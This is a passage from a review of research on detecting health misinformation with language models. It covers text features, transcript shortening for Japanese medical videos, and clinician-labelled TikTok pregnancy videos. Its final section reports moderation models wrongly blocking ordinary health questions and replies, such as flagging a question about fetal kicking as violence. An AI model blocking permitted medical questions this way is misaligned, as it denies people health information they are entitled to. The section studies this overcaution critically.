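| Affiliation | Less | More | Not reported |
| Family | Not reported | Less | Less |
| LIWC's "authentic" score | Lower | Not reported | Lower |

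The first two studies used similar comparison groups, so their results probably conflict because they found the misinformation in different ways. Mu and colleagues searched millions of tweets for matches to known claims. Shahi and colleagues took tweets that fact-checkers had cited. Organisations or celebrities ran about 70% of the accounts behind those tweets, compared with 11% in the background group, and such accounts tend to write more formally. Shahi and colleagues also used machine translation to put many of the misinformation tweets into English, while the background tweets were originally in English.

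### Readability and fear

*Linguistic Patterns in Pandemic-Related Content* (Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao, 2025) measured readability, punctuation and the use of eight fear-related words, including "panic", "crisis" and "warning", in three collections.

| Collection | Items | Reading ease | Grade level | Fear words | Exclamation marks per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 "false narratives" | 7,588 | 11 | 15.5 | 0.077 | 0.009 |
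| General COVID-19 posts | 10,700 | 44 | 11.1 | 0.031 | 0.056 |
| Monkeypox posts | 5,787 | 56 | 8.9 | 0.031 | 0.120 |

The paper describes its fear-word figures as rates per word, which would mean that one in every 13 words in the false narratives is a fear word. The spread of the figures fits counts per post much better. If they are counts per post, a fear word occurs about once in every 13 false narratives and once in every 32 other posts.

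Sikosana and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 misinformation uses complex language to look authoritative and frightening words to stir the reader. Their comparison of general posts with "false narratives" does not separate true from false texts well enough to show this. The general posts come from *Fighting an Infodemic* by Patwa, Sharma and colleagues (2020), and 5,100 of the 10,700 are fake. The "false narratives" come from the *Covid-19 Fake News Infodemic Research Dataset (CoVID19-FNIR Dataset)* by Saenz, Kalathur Gopal and Shukla (2021), which has one file of fake news and another of true news. If the 7,588 "false narratives" include both files, both groups mix true and false texts.

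Saenz and colleagues also removed special characters from their data. If these included full stops, the formulas would treat a whole post as one sentence. For a 36-word post with three sentences, this alone would lower the reading ease by 24 points, compared with the 33-point gap between the two COVID-19 collections.

Readability formulas are unreliable on short posts. One popular false narrative, "Taking chlorine dioxide helps fight coronavirus," has a reading ease score of 3, which counts as very difficult, though most adults could read it easily. Replacing "coronavirus" with "COVID" raises the score to 46. "Coronavirus" was one of the ten most frequent words in the fake posts that Patwa and colleagues collected, but not in the real ones. The readability gap may therefore partly reflect which name people used for the disease.

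### Persuasive strategies

Kamali, Romain and colleagues (2022), in *Using Persuasive Writing Strategies to Explain and Detect Health Misinformation*, had experts label persuasive techniques in 242 written health articles, containing 5,666 sentences. Each article accompanies a claim that fact-checkers had rated. A master's student in health communication labelled all the articles, and at least one of two professors checked the work. On 25 articles that all three labelled, agreement averaged a kappa of 0.88, which is very high for such a subtle task.

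The scheme has twelve main strategies. RoBERTa was trained on 193 articles and then labelled individual sentences in the other 49, with two sentences of context on each side. GPT-3.5 received a description of each strategy and only had to decide whether it occurred anywhere in an article. The table's two columns of scores are therefore not comparable.

| Strategy | Labels in the collection | F1, RoBERTa (sentences) | F1, GPT-3.5 (articles) |
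|---|---|---|---|
| Establishing legitimacy | 1,045 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Narrative with details | 555 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Distinctive linguistic features | 516 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Biased reasoning | 382 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Inappropriate use of scientific evidence | 294 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Anecdotes and personal experience as evidence | 239 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Emotional appeals | 208 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Highlighting uncertainty and risk | 177 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
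| Distrusting government or corporations | 104 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Rhetorical tricks | 60 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Politicising health issues | 54 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Exploiting science's limitations | 7 | Too few to test | 0.07 |

RoBERTa did best on "distinctive linguistic features", most of which are visible on the page. Within that group, its F1 by label was 0.79 for words in capitals, 0.73 for bold, underlined or italic text and 0.69 for heavy punctuation. It was 0.19 for appeals to fear, and the model found none of the 25 sentences that experts had labelled as appeals to anger. Newer models would probably recognise more of these appeals.

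Kamali and colleagues then tested whether information about the strategies helps a model predict if a claim is true. They compared expert labels with RoBERTa's predicted labels. The scores are macro F1.

| Model and input | No strategy labels | Predicted labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, claim | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| RoBERTa, claim and article | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4, claim and article | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

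RoBERTa did better with expert labels but worse with predicted ones, presumably because so many of the predictions were wrong. The effect of predicted labels on GPT-4 is unclear. The paper's appendix shows a small gain, from 0.89 without labels to 0.91 with predicted ones, but the main results show none. With 49 test articles, all of these GPT-4 results differ by about two articles at most.

The benefit of the expert labels is also hard to attribute to style. RoBERTa scored 0.87 when given only those labels, without the claim or the article, well above the 0.77 it scored by reading the article. But some of the labels give the model part of the answer because they record the results of fact-checking. For example, the experts noted whether the details of a story were "verified to be false" and whether a cited source was "verified to be credible".

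A second experiment avoided that problem. Given one example of each strategy, an older GPT-3 model marked the strategies in articles about a claim and then judged the claim. On 200 claims with three possible verdicts, its F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.48 when it had the articles but skipped the marking step. The gain is promising, but with 200 claims, each score has a margin of error of about seven points.

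### A high score from the source of the text

A detector can also appear to recognise misinformation when it has learned where the texts came from. In *Intervention in Health Misinformation Using Large Language Models*, Malek, Griffin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on the two COVID-19 datasets that Sikosana's team had used. All of the texts were short posts and claims in English, with no videos or transcripts. BERT and T5 each classified 98% of the test texts correctly, and GPT-2 classified 95% correctly.

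In both datasets, the true texts come from official or news accounts, and many of the false ones come from fact-checkers' websites. In the data from Patwa and colleagues, the real posts average 32 words and the fake ones 22. The real posts often use words typical of official bulletins, such as "cases", "tests" and "confirmed". A support vector machine that used only word frequencies had an F1 of 93% on this dataset. A model could do very well here by learning to recognise health agency announcements, but that would help little with a video of a doctor chatting to the camera.

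Malek and colleagues also tested BERT on 500 pieces of AI-written misinformation. It missed 15, while an earlier detector missed 27. These errors are false negatives, though the paper calls them false positives. The reported results include no accurate AI-written texts, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

The same project sorted misinformation by subject. A topic model, which groups texts with similar content, divided 18,018 texts from a fact-checking database into topics, and ChatGPT arranged the topics into 13 themes. The largest were vaccines (20%) and conspiracy theories (19%). When ChatGPT later chose a theme for each of 130 individual texts, its choice matched the earlier sorting 82% of the time. It had the most trouble with government, with deaths and statistics, and with a leftover group of minor topics. A theme can help a moderator choose a suitable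 correction, but it is not evidence that a text is false, because accurate posts discuss vaccines too.

### Whether a detector uses a feature

Even if a feature differs between true and false texts, a detector may not rely on it. A model's output might depend on the name "Gates", which may appear in angry tweets, rather than on anger words. It might also depend on a feature that does not differ between true and false texts.

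Researchers can test which wording a detector uses as evidence in several ways. They can remove a feature in an ablation test, as Papadamou and colleagues did with their inputs. Attribution methods estimate how much each word contributed to a model's output, for example by masking one word at a time. Researchers can also rewrite a text so that only one thing changes. For the garlic video, they could write angry and calm versions of both the false claim and accurate advice. A detector that uses anger as evidence would flag the angry versions more often, whether or not the advice was accurate.

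The experiments by Kamali and colleagues come close to an ablation. RoBERTa's results changed when the strategy labels changed, so the model used the labels. The experiments do not show that it detects the same strategies in an article without labels.

An LLM's own explanation is weaker evidence. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 rejected a claim that the government was banning organic farming, and cited the fear and exaggeration in the article. It may instead have relied on information from its training that no such ban existed. Testing it on a calm version of the same article would help show whether the wording mattered.

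Whether a detector relies on writing style matters because people can easily repeat an old falsehood in a new style. Mu and colleagues also note that classifiers based on writing style do less well on misinformation their training data did not cover.

### From written posts to speech

Some of the signals in these studies do not exist in speech. Capital letters and bold type were among the features that RoBERTa recognised best. Quotation marks, semicolons and dashes were three of the ten LIWC categories most strongly linked to misinformation in the tweets that Mu and colleagues studied.

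Some speech recognisers, such as Whisper, predict punctuation, while other software produces only lower-case words with no punctuation. An exclamation mark in a transcript is therefore the software's prediction based on the speech, and how often it appears may depend on which program made the transcript.

Readability scores have the same problem. Removing the two inner full stops from the 25-word passage about the neighbour makes it one sentence and raises its grade level from 1.8 to 8.3, although the words are the same. If one group of videos has uploaded subtitles and another has automatic ones, a detector could mistake this difference for one of style.

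Transcription preserves word counts better, although the counts don't capture anger that a speaker expresses only by tone. Speech also tends to contain more pronouns than writing, so a pronoun rate that is unusual in a tweet may be ordinary in a video.

These studies give little direct evidence about video. Kamali and colleagues excluded claims that did not originate in text. The small study by Schmidt and colleagues used the sentiment of video transcripts, but it could not separate differences in style from differences between platforms. A better test would compare true and false videos from the same platform, on the same topics and with similar speakers, all transcribed by the same program.

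## Shortening the transcripts of long Japanese medical videos

Developers often shorten long transcripts before giving them to a detector, which can also change the speaker's wording. They do this because long inputs cost more to process and LLMs sometimes overlook what is in the middle of them. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, tried three ways of shortening transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos. Their detector missed one of 64 misinformation videos when given full transcripts, and 32, 14 and 9 when given the three shortened versions.

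In the YouTube search audit, GPT-4 Turbo did about as well on truncated text as on full text. That result may not apply here, because truncation leaves the remaining words unchanged, while two of the three methods here can replace the speaker's words with an LLM's.

### The videos and the detector

Ten crowd workers collected 921 videos on alternative medicine, COVID-19, cancer treatment, HPV vaccines and the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate. One of the three authors did all the labelling, marking a video "Fake" if it contained false or misleading information that could harm the health of someone who believed it, and "Real" if it was medically valid and carried little risk of harm. The team excluded videos that mainly expressed opinions and kept only those with transcripts of at least 10,000 Japanese characters, very roughly half an hour of speech, which left 64 Fake videos and 10 Real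 ones.

Whisper transcribed the speech, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then corrected wrongly chosen characters. Such errors are common because many Japanese words sound alike, such as those for "antibody" and "replacement", which are both pronounced *kōtai*. An LLM had therefore edited even the "full" transcripts, and it may also have tidied some of the speech.

The detector was CALM3-22B-Chat, a 22-billion-parameter model that the Japanese company CyberAgent built for Japanese and English. It accepts 16,384 tokens at a time, enough for every full transcript in the study. It was last updated on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 1 July 2024, so it is much older than the paper. Using the same prompt each time, the model labeled each video Real or Fake from its title, description and one version of its transcript.

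### Four versions of each transcript

The first version was the full transcript, and the second was a summary written by Qwen2-7B, a small LLM. If the speaker in the garlic video says, "I don't know, maybe it's just us, but the garlic water kind of cleared it up," a summary might read, "The speaker suggests that garlic water may be effective against COVID-19." The summary keeps the claim but loses the hesitant, chatty phrasing.

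The third version consisted of retrieved passages. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a long text for the parts most relevant to a query and passes only those to the LLM. Wake and colleagues used a method that Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *RAPTOR*, designed for questions whose answers are scattered across a long document. In its original form it works as follows:

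1. The program splits the text into chunks of about 100 tokens, without cutting any sentence in two.
2. A small language model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The program groups chunks with similar embeddings. A chunk may belong to several groups.
4. An LLM summarises each group. The program embeds and groups these summaries in turn, and repeats the process until it has a tree with the original chunks at the bottom and broad summaries at the top.
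5. The program embeds the query and compares it with every chunk and summary, using the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings: q · c / (|q| |c|). It takes the closest matches until it reaches a limit, which was 2,000 tokens in the main experiments.

The retrieved text can therefore mix the speaker's words with an LLM's summaries of them. Sarthi and colleagues found small fabrications in about 4% of the summaries they checked, though these had no visible effect on the answers. RAPTOR gave the best results of the retrieval methods compared in *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs* (2025), so a poor choice of retriever probably does not explain its results here. Both papers tested question answering, where finding the passage with the answer may be enough, but a verdict on a whole video can depend on many passages.

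For the fourth version, an LLM went through the transcript in chunks and copied the medical and health-related sentences verbatim, with some of the surrounding text. In the garlic video, it would probably keep "garlic water cures COVID-19". It might drop "two days later my sister was dancing", which contains no medical term but is the speaker's evidence for the claim.

### Results

| Input | Fake, flagged (TP) | Fake, passed (FN) | Real, passed (TN) | Real, flagged (FP) | Accuracy | MCC |
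|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 63 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.905 | 0.524 |
| Summary | 32 | 32 | 8 | 2 | 0.541 | 0.206 |
| Retrieved passages | 50 | 14 | 7 | 3 | 0.770 | 0.365 |
| Extracted sentences | 55 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 0.824 | 0.391 |

Even the smallest rise in false negatives, from one to nine, is unlikely to be due to chance. In the least favourable case, the model missed nine Fake videos only with the extracted sentences and a different one only with the full transcript. If the choice of input made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

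Wake and colleagues conclude that a full transcript may be safer than a shortened one when it fits within the model's limit and the cost is acceptable. Their results support this for a moderator who mainly wants to avoid missing harmful videos, at least with this model. However, with full transcripts the detector also flagged six of the ten Real videos.

### What shortening did to the language

To find out why the misses rose, the team measured how often certain kinds of word occurred in each version. They used the Japanese edition of LIWC and two lists of their own. One list contained hedges, divided into conversational ones ("maybe", "kind of", "I wonder") and formal ones ("it is considered that", "in some cases"). The other contained institutional and technical terms, which connect medical information to public bodies, professional qualifications, procedures or research. For each video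 they calculated

Δ = rate in the full transcript − rate in the shortened version

and tested whether the median Δ differed from zero, with a correction for the number of tests.

| Kind of word | Summary | Retrieved passages | Extracted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational hedges | Fewer | Fewer | No significant change |
| Formal hedges | More | No significant change | No significant change |
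| Certainty ("certain" in LIWC) | Fewer | No significant change | No significant change |
| Emotion | Fewer | No significant change | No significant change |
| Social processes | Fewer | No significant change | No significant change |
| Institutional and technical terms | More | More | No significant change |

The largest change was in the summaries, where conversational hedges fell by about four fifths, to 9 per 1,000 words. Formal hedges rose to 5 per 1,000, which offset only a small part of the drop. Words for positive emotion fell by about 26%, words for negative emotion by 13% and social words by 10%. In the retrieved passages, institutional and technical terms rose from about 4.6 to 6.6 per 1,000 words. They also became more common in the summaries, although the words for "paper" and "hospital" became rarer.

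The summaries used both words of certainty and tentative words less often than the talks did, so a simple gain in confidence does not explain the errors. The researchers had suspected that the summaries would sound more certain.

The extracted sentences barely differed from the full transcripts in style, and their main defect was missing content. In eight randomly chosen videos, one author marked 845 medical or health-related sentences. The LLM had extracted 192 of them, a recall of 22.7%, and recall was below 50% in every video. Precision was 77.7%, and the errors included occasional greetings.

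Surprisingly, the detector still caught 55 of the 64 Fake videos when its input lacked so much of the medical content. A quarter of the relevant sentences may be enough to identify most Fake videos. The title and description may also have helped considerably, since they accompanied every version of the transcript. In the YouTube search audit, a title alone was at least as useful to a simple classifier as a transcript. Wake and colleagues did not run the model on titles and descriptions alone, which would have shown how much any version of the transcript added.

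### Does a shortened talk look more authoritative?

Wake and colleagues suggest that shortening turns a rambling, emotional talk into a coherent text full of official-sounding vocabulary, which the model then mistakes for reliable medical information. Research on other kinds of text makes this plausible. Mount Sinai's press release *Can Medical AI Lie?* (February 2026) describes a study in which researchers inserted false recommendations into hospital discharge notes and found that several LLMs accepted them as ordinary guidance. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that errors in such notes fooled the models more often than errors in social media conversations. However, discharge notes and social media conversations differ in much more than tone, and the study did not test whether shortening a text makes it more convincing.

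The Japanese experiment does not establish the cause either. The model had eight more misses with the extracted sentences than with the full transcript, although the use of hedges and technical terms did not change significantly, so missing content can apparently cause misses without a change of style. The summaries and retrieved passages may have lost content too. Wake and colleagues did not check whether each Fake video's summary still contained its false claims. If a summariser drops the one dangerous sentence from an hour of sensible advice, the model may be right to label the summary Real.

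The rate of technical terms can also rise without an LLM adding any. A 10,000-word transcript with 46 such terms has a rate of 4.6 per 1,000 words. Deleting 3,000 words of small talk that contain none of them raises the rate to 6.6, the same rise the team measured in the retrieved passages.

The emotion words only partly fit the hypothesis. In the English tweets that Mu and colleagues studied, misinformation contained more negative words and fewer positive ones than other tweets. Summarizing removed a larger share of the transcripts' positive words than of their negative ones. If the detector relied on the same pattern, this change should have made it more likely to flag the summaries as misinformation.

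The study's existing data would allow a better test of whether an authoritative tone misleads the model. If it does, the Fake videos that the model passed should be the ones whose summaries lost the most hedges or gained the most technical terms. The published comparisons pool all the videos, so they do not show whether this happened. An experiment could go further by restoring the conversational hedges to the summaries without changing the claims, then rerunning the detector.

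### Which input was best?

A program that always answered Fake would have an accuracy of 0.865 on these 74 videos, compared with 0.905 for the model with the full transcript, a difference of three videos. The model correctly labeled four videos Real and wrongly labeled one Fake video Real. A split of four to one is well within the range of chance (p = 0.375). The full transcript still gave the model some useful information, since four of its five Real answers were correct, and picking five videos at random would do that well less than once in a thousand attempts.

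The full transcript scores highest on accuracy and MCC, but not on balanced accuracy, which gives the ten Real videos as much weight as the 64 Fake ones.

| Input | Fake videos flagged (95% range) | Real videos passed (95% range) | Balanced accuracy | "Real" answers, of 74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 98% (92–100%) | 40% (17–69%) | 0.69 | 5 |
| Summary | 50% (38–62%) | 80% (49–94%) | 0.65 | 40 |
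| Retrieved passages | 78% (67–86%) | 70% (40–89%) | 0.74 | 21 |
| Extracted sentences | 86% (75–92%) | 60% (31–83%) | 0.73 | 15 |
| Always answering Fake | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |

The ranges are Wilson intervals, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend for small tests because the usual formula tends to give ranges that are too narrow. For a share p of n videos, with z = 1.96, the interval is

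[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

MCC and balanced accuracy disagree because MCC depends on the mix of videos in the test. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive the relation:

MCC = √[(φ − φ²) / (β − β²)] × (2 × balanced accuracy − 1)

Here φ is the share of Fake videos in the test set and β is the share of videos that the detector flags. With φ at 0.865, the square root is 1.36 when the model is given the full transcript and flags 93% of the videos, and 0.76 when it is given the retrieved passages and flags 72%. On this test set, the formula therefore favours a detector that nearly always answers Fake.

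The results depend on the share of videos that are Fake. If half were Fake, MCC would be 0.47 for the full transcript, 0.48 for both retrieved passages and extracted sentences, and 0.31 for summaries. If 12% were Fake, the share of misinformation that Science Feedback measured on YouTube, the ranking by accuracy would reverse. Summaries would be the most accurate at 76% and the full transcript the least accurate at 47%, because it led the model to flag so many Real videos. These figures assume that the rates in the table would hold for other sets of videos.

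Shortening the transcripts may mainly have made the model more likely to answer Real, which it did five times with the full transcripts and 40 times with the summaries. If so, misses would rise and false alarms would fall, as they would with a higher flagging threshold, even if the model were no worse at telling the videos apart.

The extra Real answers were little better than random, though. The model gave 16 more Real answers with the retrieved passages than with the full transcripts, a net increase of 13 for Fake videos and three for Real ones. Randomly switching 16 of the 69 videos it flagged with the full transcripts to Real would have included one or two Real videos. The summaries and extracted sentences also did better than random switching by only about one Real video each. Shortening may have both shifted the model's default answer and removed useful evidence.

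Ten Real videos are too few to separate these effects. Each one moves balanced accuracy by five percentage points, so the retrieved passages would no longer score higher than the full transcript if the model had flagged one more Real video when using them. The largest difference on Real videos, four passed with full transcripts against eight with summaries, could also be due to chance, because a paired test cannot give a p-value below 0.125 for it, however the correct answers overlap. A study would need roughly 100 Real videos to estimate the share passed within about ten percentage points.

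The labels add further uncertainty because one person judged which videos were Real, and changing a single label would noticeably alter the results for that class.

A larger study could separate the two effects by using the probability that the model assigns to each answer. Researchers could set a threshold for each type of input so that the detector always flagged the same share of Real videos, then count the Fake videos it missed. If the detector still missed fewer with the full transcript, the shortened versions must have lost useful evidence.

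### Shortening with newer models

The summaries came from a small 2024 model, and a stronger one might keep more of what matters. However, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human and LLM summaries of scientific texts and found that the human lead grew with document length. From the shortest third of the documents to the longest, it rose from 0.18 to 0.54 points for informativeness and from 0.26 to 0.57 for faithfulness to the source. If the same holds for speech, LLM summaries would be least reliable for the long videos that most need shortening.

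Asking the summariser to be accurate may not help. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), LLMs often turned narrow findings into broader claims. One abstract supported the Mediterranean diet for preventing further illness in existing patients, and an LLM's summary recommended it to such patients as a preferred diet. A prompt that stressed accuracy made overgeneralisation about twice as likely. A summary of a health video could also contain a stronger claim than the speaker made, and the detector would then be assessing the summariser's claim instead of the speaker's.

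In *Parthenon Law* (2026), a system built on GPT-5.4-mini did worse on legal tasks as the source documents grew longer, and ready-made summaries did not fix this. Its performance dropped most on tasks that required exact facts, when the model worked from a summary instead of using it to find the relevant passage in the original.

A detector could apply the same lesson by using a shortened transcript only to locate suspect passages and then judging those passages in their original words. The datasets that Matos and colleagues built would help to test this design because they mark where each false claim occurs. Researchers can therefore check whether a detector found the right passage as well as whether it gave the right verdict. Wake and colleagues published their code and prompts but withheld the Japanese videos and labels, citing YouTube's rules, privacy and the risk of defamation. Anyone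 who wants to repeat their experiment with a current model must first build a new collection.

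## Checking pregnancy advice on TikTok, claim by claim and video by video

When a detector first locates suspect passages and then judges them, its model may be much better at one task than the other. In *RELIANCE*, Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026) compared the two on TikTok videos about pregnancy, birth and the weeks after birth. They asked LLMs to check single claims that clinicians had picked out, and then to judge whole videos.

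### Inaccurate and harmful

The team chose 56 questions that pregnant women might ask, drawing on earlier collections of real questions, professional guidance, the clinicians' own practice and suggestions from GPT-4o. In January 2025 they searched TikTok for each question from a new account and kept the top six results, 336 videos in all. Gemini 2.0 Flash transcribed the speech and on-screen text and described the visuals.

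Three clinicians watched each video alongside its transcripts, marked the passages that contained medical information, and labeled each passage for accuracy and harm. They counted a passage as inaccurate if scientific evidence did not support it or if it was not part of standard clinical practice, and as harmful if it was medically dangerous. The team merged overlapping passages and kept the 409 on which at least two clinicians agreed.

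Two examples in the paper show why the accuracy and harm labels differ. "You should eat vegetables to make your baby smarter" is inaccurate but harmless, since a viewer who believes it would at worst eat more vegetables. A creator's claim that "our fertility cocktail will improve your fertility" is inaccurate and harmful, since a viewer might drink an untested mixture or put off seeing a doctor. A moderator with only an accuracy label would have no reason to deal with the second video first.

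"Inaccurate" here covers both untested claims and claims known to be false. Grading a video's evidence would keep the two separate.

| Unit | Accurate | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 69.9% | 16.2% |
| Videos | 59.4% | 33.3% |

Videos do worse than passages, presumably because one bad passage is enough for a whole video to be rated bad. The paper's text sometimes mixes figures for the two. Its abstract says that nearly 60% of the health information is accurate, which is the figure for videos. Elsewhere it says that about 40% of the information is inaccurate and that about 75% of this is harmful. If everything harmful is also inaccurate, then 54% of the inaccurate passages and 82% of the inaccurate videos in the table are harmful.

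The clinicians did not always agree. One accepted a video's statement that doctors diagnose a shortage of amniotic fluid from a measurement below 5 cm, while another used a 2 cm by 2 cm pocket of fluid as the criterion. Two others disagreed on whether hot baths raise the risk of miscarriage.

The share of misinformation also depends on what people search for. In May 2026, *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* compared three ways of searching TikTok about breast cancer. Possible misinformation appeared in 6% to 7% of relevant results for queries in medical language and about 54% for queries about alternative medicine or avoiding treatment. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 40% of pregnancy videos that were inaccurate, because the breast cancer audit counted only specific, potentially harmful claims visible in a single screenshot.

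The correlations of views, likes and followers with accuracy were all between −0.05 and 0, so a detector would gain almost nothing from using these numbers.

### One claim or a whole video

In the claim-level test, each model received a passage the clinicians had marked, with the full transcript as context, and assessed whether the passage was accurate and whether it was harmful. In the video-level test, it assessed the content as a whole. All the models worked from text, so none saw the video.

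The table gives the percentage of correct answers. MedGemma is Google's medical model. The last row shows the score for always answering "accurate" or "not harmful".

| Model | Accuracy label, passages | Accuracy label, videos | Harm label, passages | Harm label, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3 | 84.2 | 89.1 | 85.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 80.3 | 68.4 | 84.7 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.2 | 67.7 | 81.3 | 69.2 |
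| Qwen3-14B | 77.2 | 66.9 | 82.5 | 74.4 |
| Constant answer | 69.9 | 59.4 | 83.8 | 66.7 |

Balloli and colleagues describe the gap between the two tests as about 15%. On the accuracy label, scores fell by 12.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 11.9 for MedGemma, 10.3 for Qwen3-14B and only 3.1 for Gemini. The 15% figure fits the relative drop for GPT-4o mini (from 80.2 to 67.7, or 16%) and MedGemma.

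The paper also concludes that most models detect harm better than inaccuracy. This is open to doubt for passages, because most are harmless and a program that never reported harm would be right 83.8% of the time, more often than GPT-4o mini or Qwen3-14B.

Larger models did not clearly do better. Four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters had broadly similar results, which Balloli and colleagues take as a sign that better training data on reproductive health would help more than a larger model. That is a reasonable interpretation for small models of one family, but the results are weak evidence about models many times larger.

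Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash search Google did not help either. Its accuracy stayed the same on passages and fell 3.7 points on videos, a drop of about one answer in a test of only 30 samples.

### Why whole videos were harder

Small error rates on single claims can add up over a video. Suppose that a video has three passages, that a model judges each one correctly with probability s, and that its errors are independent. It calls a fully accurate video accurate only if it gets all three passages right:

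s³

It flags a video with one inaccurate passage unless it misses that passage and also passes the other two:

1 − (1 − s)s²

With s at 0.8, these come to 51% and 87%. If 59.4% of the videos are accurate, the model is right on 66% of all videos. GPT-4o mini judged 80.2% of passages correctly and 67.7% of videos, two rates that would be equal if each video had only one passage.

The 336 videos average about 1.2 passages each (409 in total), too few for errors to add up much. So the difficulty is more likely to be finding the claim that needs checking among everything else in the transcript.

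However, the video-level scores probably cover only 133 videos rather than 336. The paper does not give the number, but only about 66 of the 409 passages were harmful, too few for a third of 336 videos (112) to be harmful. All eight video-level scores in the table also correspond to whole numbers of videos out of 133; Gemini's 84.2%, for instance, is 112 of 133. With 133 videos, each would have about three labelled passages, and accumulating errors could account for most of the drop in the three weaker models. For Gemini, the same calculation predicts 76%, well below its actual score.

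With 133 videos, the 95% range for Gemini's 84.2% is 77% to 89%. Its lead over MedGemma would be 21 videos, which is too many to attribute to chance, regardless of how many videos both models got wrong.

Part of the drop in scores from passages to videos may come from the test itself. The clinicians agreed on accuracy 83% of the time for passages but 68% for videos, where random labelling would give 50% agreement. The videos were also more evenly split between accurate and inaccurate, so giving the same answer every time scored lower on them. Relative to that baseline, the three weaker models did almost as well on videos as on passages, and Gemini did better on videos.

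The published prompt is also somewhat ambiguous, because it asks whether a text is accurate without saying whether one wrong sentence makes a whole video inaccurate. A model could detect an error in an otherwise sound video and still reasonably answer "yes".

Finding the claims may still be difficult. Balloli and colleagues first planned to have LLMs split each transcript into separate facts for the clinicians to label. The facts were inconsistently worded, sometimes wrong, and often missing context from an earlier sentence. Switching models and adding worked examples to the prompt did not fix this, so the clinicians chose the passages by hand.

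Farid, Alam and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages*, where they had small models extract health claims from the transcripts of 286 videos, mostly about mental health. On the English transcripts, the best model had 87% precision but 41% recall, so it missed more than half of the claims an expert had marked. The Japanese extraction experiment missed an even larger share of medical sentences.

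Fine-tuned classifiers can do much better on familiar subjects. In *ViClaim*, Giedemann, von Däniken and colleagues (2025) trained models on short YouTube videos about topics other than health. The models labelled sentences as claims worth checking, other factual claims or opinions, and the best model had an F1 of 0.90 for claims worth checking. The average F1 over the three labels fell from about 0.84 to between 0.69 and 0.80 on topics left out of the training data, depending on the model and topic.

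People also disagree about which passages to pick. When Giedemann and colleagues let annotators choose passages themselves instead of labelling fixed sentences, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was below 0.2. A model is therefore not necessarily wrong when it picks different passages than the clinicians did.

Researchers could tell whether a model missed a claim or misjudged it by having the model quote every claim it checks in a video and give a verdict on each. If the model doesn't quote the inaccurate passage, it failed to find it. If it quotes the passage but gives the wrong verdict, it lacked the medical knowledge or misread the context.

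### Confidence and disagreement

The models also had to state how confident they were. Such a figure would give an operator a threshold to adjust, provided that it means something. Balloli and colleagues used two measures of this. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

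Here n_b is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the label applies and 0 if it does not. Lower values are better for both measures.

The team found the models generally well calibrated, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and MedGemma the best. But good calibration alone does not make a detector useful. About 70% of the passages in this set are accurate, so a program that called every passage accurate with 70% confidence would have a calibration error near zero and would never find a mistake. Its Brier score of 0.21 would reflect only the overall share of accurate passages.

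The models often disagreed, so combining their answers by majority vote might improve accuracy. The best trio was Gemini 2.5 Flash, MedGemma and Qwen3-14B. If their errors were independent, a vote would be right on about 91% of passages, compared with 87% for Gemini alone. On whole videos it would be right only 83% of the time, slightly less than Gemini alone, because the two weaker models would outvote Gemini too often. Real models share some of their errors, and the team picked the trio using the same labels it used to measure the trio's accuracy, so even the gain on passages needs to be tested on new videos.

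### Moderation models and ordinary questions

Companies often place a moderation model in front of an LLM to block dangerous requests and replies. The moderation model screens for content such as violence or self-harm and does not check whether a statement is true. But if it blocks a harmless question about pregnancy, the LLM cannot check the video.

Balloli and colleagues tried three such models on their questions and transcripts, and then on the LLMs' replies. OpenAI's omni-moderation flagged two of the 56 questions (3.57%). It classified "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence, apparently because of the word "kicking", although the question was about a fetus. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma flagged none of the questions.

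Llama Guard flagged 4.2% of replies, ShieldGemma 0.5% and omni-moderation 0.1%. Most of Llama Guard's flags were for "specialized advice". Nearly every useful reply to these questions contains medical information, so a model that applied this category consistently would flag almost all of them. The three models follow different rules, and the paper warns against ranking them by these rates.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in a larger test, which gave moderation models 1,000 ordinary questions from medical exams. Llama Guard wrongly blocked 7.4% of them, ShieldGemma 5.3% and omni-moderation 0.2%. The first two were smaller versions than those in the pregnancy study, and exam questions contain more drug names and doses than TikTok searches do. A low false alarm rate on one kind of health question therefore doesn't guarantee a low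 rate on another.

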